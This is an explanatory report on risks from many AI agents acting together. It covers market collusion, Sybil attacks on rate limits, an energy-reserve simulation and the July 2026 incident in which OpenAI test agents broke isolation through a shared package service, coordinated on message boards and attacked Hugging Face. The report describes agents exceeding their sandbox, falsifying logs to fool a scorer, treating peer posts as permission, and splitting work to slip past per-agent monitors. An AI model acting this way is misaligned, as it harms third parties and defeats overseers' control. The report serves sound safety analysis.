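These results all come from simplified markets. Real traders join and leave, hold assets for different lengths of time and use different methods. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say theirs is limited by its use of two-firm markets without contracts or new entrants. They also note in their review that some learning methods reach the ordinary competitive result in certain games, and that some apparent collusion may come from programs experimenting too little.

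Programs may also learn to collude too slowly. Dou and colleagues' programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a second during American trading hours, that would take from about three years to more than 8,000. At a thousand periods a second, the fastest would need less than a day, but the slowest would need more than eight years. Firms can avoid the wait by training programs in simulated markets, as some already do, but programs that learned to collude with one set of simulated rivals might not collude with real ones. Speed is less of an obstacle for language models. In the runs where Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program took action, its first warning or penalty took effect around the fifth round on average.

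Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion when there is no agreement or intent. That is a serious objection to punishing the firms, but a poor reason to ignore the effect on investors. The harder problem is that parallel conduct can be innocent. Ten traders may all buy wheat after the same drought report, and a firm may specialise in a product because its production costs are low. A trader who becomes cautious after heavy losses is usually being prudent, even though two programs that do the same can earn a cartel's profits.

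An investigator with access to the programs could look for punishment as Dou and colleagues did, by changing one program's orders and watching how the others respond. That test would not reveal a shared learning bias, because the others would not respond. To detect the bias, the investigator would have to compare the programs' profits with what they would have earned under competition. Dou and colleagues could calculate those competitive profits because they designed the market and knew what every asset was worth, but a regulator of a real market would have to estimate them.

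## Rate limits and quotas set per account

Financial regulators can count traders who act together as one person. Online services find this harder because they often know little about who is behind each account. Many still rely on per-account limits to protect resources that all accounts share, such as computing capacity or human reviewers' time. Some are rate limits, and others are quotas, which cap an account's use over a longer period, such as a month.

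### The token bucket

Services usually enforce rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. Each account has an imaginary bucket that gains r tokens a second, up to a maximum of b. Every request removes one token, and the service refuses requests from an account whose bucket is empty. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a common variation in which a message uses one token per byte, so large messages empty the bucket faster.

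An account that starts with a full bucket can send at most this many requests in the first t seconds:

b + r t

A full token bucket that holds 20 tokens and gains one a second allows 20 requests at once and up to 80 in the first minute. It permits short bursts but limits the long-run average to the refill rate, r.

Anthropic limits requests from programs that call its Claude models with a token bucket that refills continuously instead of resetting at fixed intervals, according to its *Rate limits*. This helps when many agents share a service. If every allowance reset on the minute, all the agents that had run out would have a reason to send their next request at the same moment.

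For n accounts, the most they can send together is n times as much:

n (b + r t)

A thousand of these accounts can send 20,000 requests at once and 1,000 a second afterwards. If the service can queue only 5,000 requests, a burst from just over 250 full buckets will overload it. An empty bucket in this example refills in 20 idle seconds, so agents that have all been waiting at least that long for the same event can send the largest possible burst when it happens.

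A per-account limit therefore caps total use only if the number of accounts is also capped. An operator who knows that number could divide the capacity equally, but most accounts are idle most of the time, so each would get far less than the service can spare. The operator could instead promise more than the service can deliver and rely on accounts being busy at different times, but this is risky even when their activity is only slightly correlated, as the variance formula for the shared database showed. Neither approach works if customers can add accounts at will. Anthropic sets its limits per organisation, so a company gets one allowance however many agents it runs, but this helps only if the company can't easily pose as several organisations.

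### One actor behind many accounts

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this problem and showed how hard it is to solve. The paper deals with peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers work together directly. These networks often protect data by keeping copies on several machines, but the copies offer little protection if one person secretly controls all of those machines. In a Sybil attack, an attacker forges multiple identities to gain this kind of control.

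A network without a central authority can test newcomers by giving each a task that takes a lot of computing power. Douceur proves that an attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as 100 members, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest member. Douceur also proves that the attacker can pass as any number of members if the network tests newcomers one after another, since the same computer is free again after each test.

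Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop an attacker from holding many identities. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak computer can pass as 100 members of a network of 1,000 if the members don't coordinate the timing of their tests of newcomers.

Douceur concludes that a large network needs a trusted authority to certify that different identities belong to different parties. A company that opens accounts is such an authority, but its rate limits are only as effective as its checks on new customers. An email address is weak evidence of a separate customer because one person can have many. A verified payment method is harder to duplicate, but it won't deter someone who values the extra allowance more than the effort of getting another.

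Some systems also depend on an authority without their designers giving it much thought. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the central allocation of those addresses. A proposed privacy improvement to the address system would have removed much of the protection this gave.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

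In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic says these three broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

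The average is about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. But the totals varied widely, from about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to more than 13 million for MiniMax. Moonshot's 3.4 million came through hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 each. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted or how often its rate limits blocked a request, so the figures don't show how much the limits slowed the copying.

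Closing accounts one at a time achieved little because new ones replaced them. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and also carried requests from unrelated customers. Individual prompts could look harmless, but patterns across accounts revealed the campaigns, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, or accounts with the same payment methods and coordinated timing.

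Anthropic has responded by building tools that look for coordinated activity across accounts and by tightening its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudsters exploited most. Both measures can burden honest users. For example, three hundred students working on the same assignment may send nearly identical prompts from one university network within the same hour, which could look like coordinated activity.

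This remains one company's accusation against its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported it as such. Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, in some cases using evidence from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

### arXiv's cap on submitters

A per-person limit may not cap the total, even when every account belongs to a different person. arXiv is a free server where researchers post papers, usually before journal review, and volunteer moderators check each submission. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at once.

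In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced the cap as a stopgap. There used to be a practical limit on how fast people could produce independent papers, and moderators restricted the few who went well beyond it. AI tools have made that limit much less useful. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

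In October, the first month under the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4 per cent more than in September. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reported that monthly submissions first passed 30,000 in March, so they grew by an average of at most about 5 per cent a month from then until September. The cap made no obvious difference to this trend, but one month is too short to judge.

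The increase doesn't show that anyone coordinated to evade the cap, because more people submitting one paper each would be enough to explain it. The rule doesn't limit how many people submit, and at two papers each, 21,076 people could have submitted October's total. The day after the announcement, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would have different co-authors submit their papers, since the cap applies only to the submitter. This could be innocent in a team of fifty people with five papers to post.

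The cap may have achieved its main purpose. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). If 500 such authors went from ten papers a month to two, that would remove 4,000 papers, but the total would still rise by 1,789 if everyone else sent 5,789 more. Nobody can tell from the published totals whether something like this happened.

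arXiv has also made it harder to become a submitter. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough, Gault reports. Douceur's proofs imply that vouching alone cannot guarantee that identities are separate. It should work better among researchers than among anonymous computers, though, because an endorser has a reputation to lose.

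### Retrying together

Agents can overload a service even if nobody wants more than a fair share. Suppose 10,000 agents use a service that can handle 2,000 requests a second and refuses the rest. A brief fault causes a request from every agent to fail at the same moment. Each agent waits one second and tries again. Any agent that is refused waits two seconds before its next attempt and, if refused again, four seconds before its last. Programmers lengthen the waits to give an overloaded service time to recover.

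| Seconds after the fault | Requests arriving | Served | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 7 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

After the third attempt, 4,000 agents give up. The service could have handled 14,000 requests in those seven seconds, but it was idle for four of them. Every agent stayed within its limit of one request a second. Longer waits would not have helped, because all the agents would still have retried at the same time.

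Random delays solve the problem. If each agent picks a random moment within the seven seconds, about 1,430 requests arrive each second on average. Because the agents choose independently, the standard deviation is only about 35. The capacity of 2,000 is 16 standard deviations above the average, so practically every agent succeeds on its first retry.

The delays must be spread over a long enough period. If the agents picked random moments within the first second, all 10,000 requests would still arrive in that second. At 2,000 requests a second, the service needs at least five seconds to handle them all, but an agent can't work this out without knowing how many other agents' requests failed. The delays must also be independent, because copies of a program that start their random-number generators from the same value will all choose the same moment.

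The operator is better placed to choose the delays because the service can count the requests it refuses. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, a customer who exceeds a limit receives an error with the time to wait before retrying. Such errors could spread out retries by giving agents different waiting times, much as different cut-off frequencies spread out the disconnection of Germany's solar inverters. If the operator calculated the wait only from each account's own bucket, identical accounts that ran out together would all retry together.

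### Four agents and one energy reserve

Agents can also exhaust a shared resource gradually, through individually reasonable requests. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, simulated four electricity users, each run by a copy of the same language model. In every round, each agent had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needed 10 kWh at night. It could store the surplus in its own battery or contribute some to a shared reserve. At night it could cut its consumption or draw on the reserve. If all four agents stored their whole surplus and cut nothing, together they needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve.

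The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full. It renewed itself in the way a fish stock does, fastest at half its capacity and hardly at all when nearly empty or nearly full:

renewal = g × level × (1 − level / capacity)

In the main comparison, the researchers changed only the growth rate g, which set the reserve's peak renewal between 9.17 and 13.75 kWh a round. They told each agent to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run. They also told the agents that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group, but did not ask them to preserve it or cooperate. The agents could see the reserve's level and expected renewal, but could not communicate or see what the others took.

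Each run lasted 24 rounds, a number the agents did not know. There were 180 runs, ten for each combination of three models and six conditions. The table gives the reserve's average shortfall below half its capacity, the level at which it renewed fastest.

| Peak renewal (kWh a round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
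| 10.00 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as peak renewal covered their 11 kWh, and ran it down when renewal fell short. At the scarcest setting, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. They then had to rely on the ordinary grid, and drew more than 93 per cent of their grid energy in the second half of the run.

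The simulation already capped each agent's requests at its own unmet demand. A fairly small reduction in use would have been enough to save the reserve. At the scarcest setting, demand exceeded peak renewal by 1.83 kWh, or about 0.46 kWh per agent, under 5 per cent of an agent's needs for the night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single policy followed by all four agents could have sustained the reserve in every condition.

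Selfishness alone does not explain the result, because in the same calculations self-interested agents sustained the reserve when they valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's. They drained it when that figure was 90 per cent. The models behaved like the less patient agents, although poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve renewed could have produced the same behaviour. At the scarcest setting, longer reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent but did not help GPT or Grok.

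The experiment used small groups of identical models with one set of instructions, so mixed groups or agents that can talk to each other might do better or worse. It also did not test any remedy. The obvious one is a quota that divides the peak renewal of 9.17 kWh equally among four agents, giving each about 2.3 kWh a night. But if the reserve fell to a quarter full, it would renew by only about 6.9 kWh a round, and without contributions, agents using their full quotas would keep taking 9.17 kWh until it was empty. A fifth agent with the same quota would also push total use above the peak renewal. A safer quota would shrink as the reserve fell and as agents joined, which would make it a shared budget rather than a fixed allowance for each agent. The volume cap in the 2010 flash crash did the opposite, letting the seller sell faster as the market deteriorated.

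## Isolation between agents: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The researchers designed the energy simulation so that its four agents could not communicate. Operators of real systems often assume the same of their agents when each runs in its own container, a computing environment isolated from the others. OpenAI made this assumption in July 2026 while testing how well its models could hack. About 1,200 of its agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

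OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published findings on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the spring onwards, including the company's own response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concentrates on what the agents did and thought between 7 and 13 July.

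### One service behind every container

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI turned off the filters that stop its commercial models from hacking, because the filters would have masked what the models could do. Safety therefore depended heavily on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another.

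The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI connected their containers to an internal service that could fetch software packages from the internet. Until early July, many containers used the same credential to log in to it. No container had a direct connection to the internet or to another container, so an inspector checking them one at a time could have approved them all. But every agent could reach the same service, and METR understands that its makers did not design it to keep different users' activity separate.

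The agents first broke their isolation by leaving notes for one another in the shared service. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note asking for it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and over time the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI says the agents built this first board with the credential it had given them, without exploiting a flaw. By 26 May, some agents had gained access to the internet, partly by using information from the board.

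OpenAI thinks its own training encouraged this. The training rewarded some agents for finding each other, even though OpenAI was relying on them to work alone. OpenAI teaches models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes some carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was unavailable. In one training run for the model behind most of the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

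### Four chances to notice

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
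| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service late on 4 July, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | Staff removed the shared credential and rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity linked to the package service | Staff stopped the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

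The responders on 27 June knew most of the important facts, including that agents in the test were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The run continued, and the agents' heavy use of the service eventually caused the outage.

Rebuilding the service erased the board as a side effect. The repair closed the routes that staff knew about but left the agents connected to one shared service. On 8 July the agents set up new boards there, using only the access they needed to install software.

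Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI largely accepts this. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have" done so.

### From a request for help to an attack

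After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for several days. Late on 8 July, one of them decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. It attributes about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

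Agents with tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved accounted for most of the discussion on the board. These tasks made up 198 of the test's 898, or 22 per cent, but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason.

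Within hours the agents had worked out the flags without solving the tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn more about this scorer. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have earned full marks with the flags they already had. The board helped to spread the mistake, which led hundreds of agents to break into Hugging Face's systems.

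On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. The intrusion into the company's servers began early the next morning. Once agents could run their own commands there, they took less than 13 hours to expand their access from one part of the system to administrator level across several clusters of machines. They also copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

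Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

The alert of 19 July came from a different break-in, into OpenAI's own systems. Agents running another internal model had found material that earlier agents left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Separating agents that run at the same time would not have prevented this, because the later agents only needed what the earlier ones had stored. In the roughly five and a half hours between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gained control of a cluster.

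### What the group added

Sharing discoveries helps most when an attack requires several of them. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of working out any given step. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 800. If the agents share what they find, each step needs only one discoverer, and the group is almost certain to finish. Copies of the same model would do worse, since they may all overlook the same step.

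The attack on Hugging Face followed this pattern. After one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, a second reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped their work to join in. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent read protected data with a credential it had found on the board.

Agents also divided the work. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more of its computing budget left. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Other agents specialised in parts of the attack, and the group developed conventions for claiming jobs, asking others to wait and vetoing plans.

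These conventions often failed. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. Other agents ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work.

Some agents risked their own tasks to help the rest. The group wanted to know how scoring worked and whether agents could replace their target programs with easier ones, but testing these ideas could crash an agent's run or make its task unsolvable. Coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left, or told reluctant agents that they had already lost their chance of passing. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then agreed because it thought its chance of passing was close to zero. A penalty on one agent's score, like the fines in the simulated markets, would do little to deter an agent willing to fail for the others.

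Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but took what other agents were doing as a reason to continue. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, although no person had given any.

Agents could also hold each other back. When one asked the group whether it should email the owner of a restricted dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it. A few agents refused to join the attack. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them sent an alert.

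Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. This is weaker evidence of peer pressure than it appears, because most of these agents were copies of one model and had already chosen to stay on the board. METR also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By this classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classification closely. Many of the agents might have attacked Hugging Face without encouragement if they had known how.

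METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, but acknowledges that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. Neither team repeated the test with properly isolated agents, which would have better measured what the board contributed.

### What the outside investigators could see

The outside team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Its agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost every record the team read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the May training runs, the later break-in at OpenAI, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's handling of the incident. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The account of the missed warnings therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

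On the first two visits, the team had records from about 285 agents, which OpenAI later estimated to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied more records, bringing the total to about 1,300 agents. To test how complete these were, the team tried to trace 100 random messages from the board. It identified the agent behind 99 and the exact action that produced 93. METR concluded that it had a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity for the period, so its counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable.

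Its account of the agents' motives is less certain. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The investigators could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. The investigators also could not question the other model, an internal research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

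OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that, when making judgement calls while drafting the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

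### Monitors that were not running

The incident is strong evidence against assuming that agents are isolated, but weaker evidence against monitors that read one agent at a time, because OpenAI was not using such monitors on these tests. The company already had monitors that read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. Its commercial products also had an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks actions requiring special permission before they happen.

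OpenAI later tried these safeguards on the incident or on the same kind of test:

| Safeguard | Result reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Instructions and surrounding software from commercial products | Could cut agents' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1 per cent of its previous level |
| Current monitoring of agents' reasoning | Would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |

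OpenAI calls the first two results preliminary, and all three come from a company with a reason to reassure its customers. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour, so the third result may not show what the monitors in use in early July would have caught. METR did not test the safeguards, though it thought the filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

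The results also don't show what would have happened after a warning. Suppose the reviewer catches nine dangerous actions in ten, and 700 agents each attempt one. If it blocks only the actions it catches, about 70 still succeed, and the agents that took them can share what they gain. If the first warning pauses every agent, the attack will almost certainly end within the first few attempts. But on 27 June OpenAI's staff received a warning, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

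A monitor also needs accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records it examined, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR finished its report without seeing that statement, and the difference remains unexplained. The agents made little effort to disguise their recorded reasoning, which is encouraging for monitoring that relies on it.

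### A rare accident or a warning

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In a post the same day, OpenAI also calls it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The claim of rarity is doubtful because, although an attack of this size may be rare, the conditions behind it seem fairly common. METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

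OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, according to its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which has updates from July to September 2026. It now attributes the intrusion to models that turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. On the same page, OpenAI still ranked the incident as the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models.

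According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for further details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters after the reports of 26 August.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package service from the research environment where the agents ran, and on 25 July stopped all use of the internal research model. It also paused reinforcement learning training for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

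OpenAI's new sandbox design assumes that agents may take over a container or a supporting service. High-risk code must run in isolated virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also restricting or replacing shared services so that agents cannot use them to get around these barriers. It had tested and approved the old sandbox. It is now building tools that use its own models to attack the new barriers regularly.

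OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Under such a rule, responders would have been expected to pause the 27 June run unless they could show that nothing was wrong, and they had already confirmed that agents were using the board.

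Some of OpenAI's changes deal with the group directly. It is writing criteria for when to escalate an incident, and these cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. It is also building tools to stop every evaluation of a given type at once, a group-wide remedy discussed later. In training, it plans to reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

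## Monitors and tests that judge one agent at a time

Monitors like those OpenAI adopted more widely after the Hugging Face incident usually check one agent's log at a time, and developers mostly test a new model by watching one copy of it work. Even when these monitors and tests work as intended, they can miss something that several agents do together, because evidence that is weak in each log can be strong when the logs are combined.

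### Half a standard deviation

Suppose a company uses 100 software agents to buy supplies, and all of them have begun to overpay one supplier slightly. A monitor scores each agent by how much more it pays than the company expected. Prices also vary for innocent reasons, such as an urgent order, so the company scales the scores so that honest agents have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3 sets off an alarm.

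If the scores follow a bell curve, an honest agent reaches a score of 3 about once in 740 checks, and an agent that overpays by half a standard deviation reaches it about once in 160. Each time all 100 agents are checked, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will set off the alarm, compared with 13 per cent if they were all honest. An investigator who followed up the alarm would find one agent whose prices looked rather high.

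The monitor could instead combine the scores of all n agents:

pooled score = (sum of the scores) / √n

Dividing the summed scores by √n keeps the standard deviation at 1 if the agents are independent. For 100 agents with an average score of 0.5, the pooled score averages 50/10, or 5. It exceeds 3 in about 98 per cent of checks, while an honest group's pooled score exceeds 3 as rarely as a single honest agent's score does.

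The same arithmetic applies to one agent over time. If an agent overpays by half a standard deviation on every purchase, its pooled score averages 3 after 36 purchases. A monitor that keeps long records can therefore catch an agent that repeatedly overpays without looking at any other agent. It is much less likely to catch a large group in which each agent overpays only once or twice.

### Which logs to add together

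The pooled score of 5 is valid only if the innocent variation in one agent's prices is independent of the variation in another's. A general price rise would break this independence by raising all 100 scores at once. The table shows the effect of a correlation r between the innocent variation in any two agents' scores. The middle column gives the pooled score corrected for the correlation, and the last column gives the false alarms if the monitor ignores the correlation.

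| Correlation r | Average pooled score of the 100 overpaying agents | Honest groups of 100 that set off the alarm if the monitor assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 18% |

More agents would not solve the problem, because with a correlation of 0.1 the corrected score cannot average more than about 1.6, however many agents overpay. The company would do better to remove the common cause, for example by comparing each price with the current market price.

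Copies of one model are especially likely to break the independence assumption because they tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name. A monitor that treated such matches as evidence of a secret agreement would wrongly flag many honest agents.

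Pooling also requires knowing which agents belong together. If the 100 overpaying agents are among 10,000 on the same platform, pooling everyone's scores gives a pooled score of only 0.5 on average. Pooling only the 100 most suspicious agents doesn't help, because even if all 10,000 were honest, the top 100 would have a pooled score of about 27. The grouping has to come from other evidence, such as a shared owner, payment method or task.

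Even when the groups are right and the scores are independent, checking many groups produces false alarms. An operator that checks 10,000 honest groups a day with an alarm threshold of 3 can expect 13 or 14 false alarms daily. With a threshold of 4, it can expect about one every three days and still catch 84 per cent of groups like the purchasing agents. With a threshold of 5, it can expect about one a year but will miss half of those groups.

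Pooling also reduces privacy. A platform that serves both a hospital and a law firm would have to link their agents' records to look for joint behaviour. In the purchasing example, the monitor needs only one score from each agent, so customers could keep their logs and share just the scores. Limiting what customers share is harder when the agents' contributions differ, because the monitor has to read what each agent did to see how the parts fit together.

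### A harmful job in harmless parts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who targeted about thirty organisations and got Claude to help by splitting the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and, over the next ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, but the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

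Dividing a job among agents does not always hide it, because one of them may still have to do something suspicious in itself, such as using a stolen password. Suppose a job includes five such steps and a monitor has a 30 per cent chance of recognising each. If these chances are independent, the monitor catches at least one step 83 per cent of the time, however many agents share the work. If the monitor has a blind spot that covers all five steps, its chance of catching any of them may be no better than 30 per cent. Anderson recommends always using a different model for the monitor than for the agents it watches, ideally one from a different model family.

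OpenAI's later tests of its automatic reviewer on the Hugging Face incident give some support for monitoring agents one at a time. Anderson also points out that agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, a monitor that stopped agents at the first sign of cheating could have kept many of them from joining the group.

### Organisations of agents

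Tests before release raise a similar question about whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a consultant's proposal, each based on a real case in which an American regulator had alleged unlawful conduct. One was to propose how a regional bank could expand and raise its profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. In the organisations, agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst worked by email. The single agent received a list of the roles and had to simulate the discussion itself. An AI grader then scored each proposal on business value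 and ethics, using criteria from Claude's published constitution for ethics.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations wrote better business proposals, but the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals earned full marks for ethics, but without refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which kind of system wrote each proposal also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated only 74 proposals and were not ethics specialists, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the gap was a quirk of the AI grader.

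Judging from the logs, the difference seems to have two causes. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all, while a single agent saw the whole problem. Agents that did raise concerns had little influence, because the others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them.

The other two tasks involved writing software. In one, agents built a news recommender, and the researchers gave false stories more views on average. In the other, agents built a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a script that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to review it. The second agent had built a more balanced system but approved the script.

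Shen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows the organisations' average score minus the single agents', with every score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
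| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

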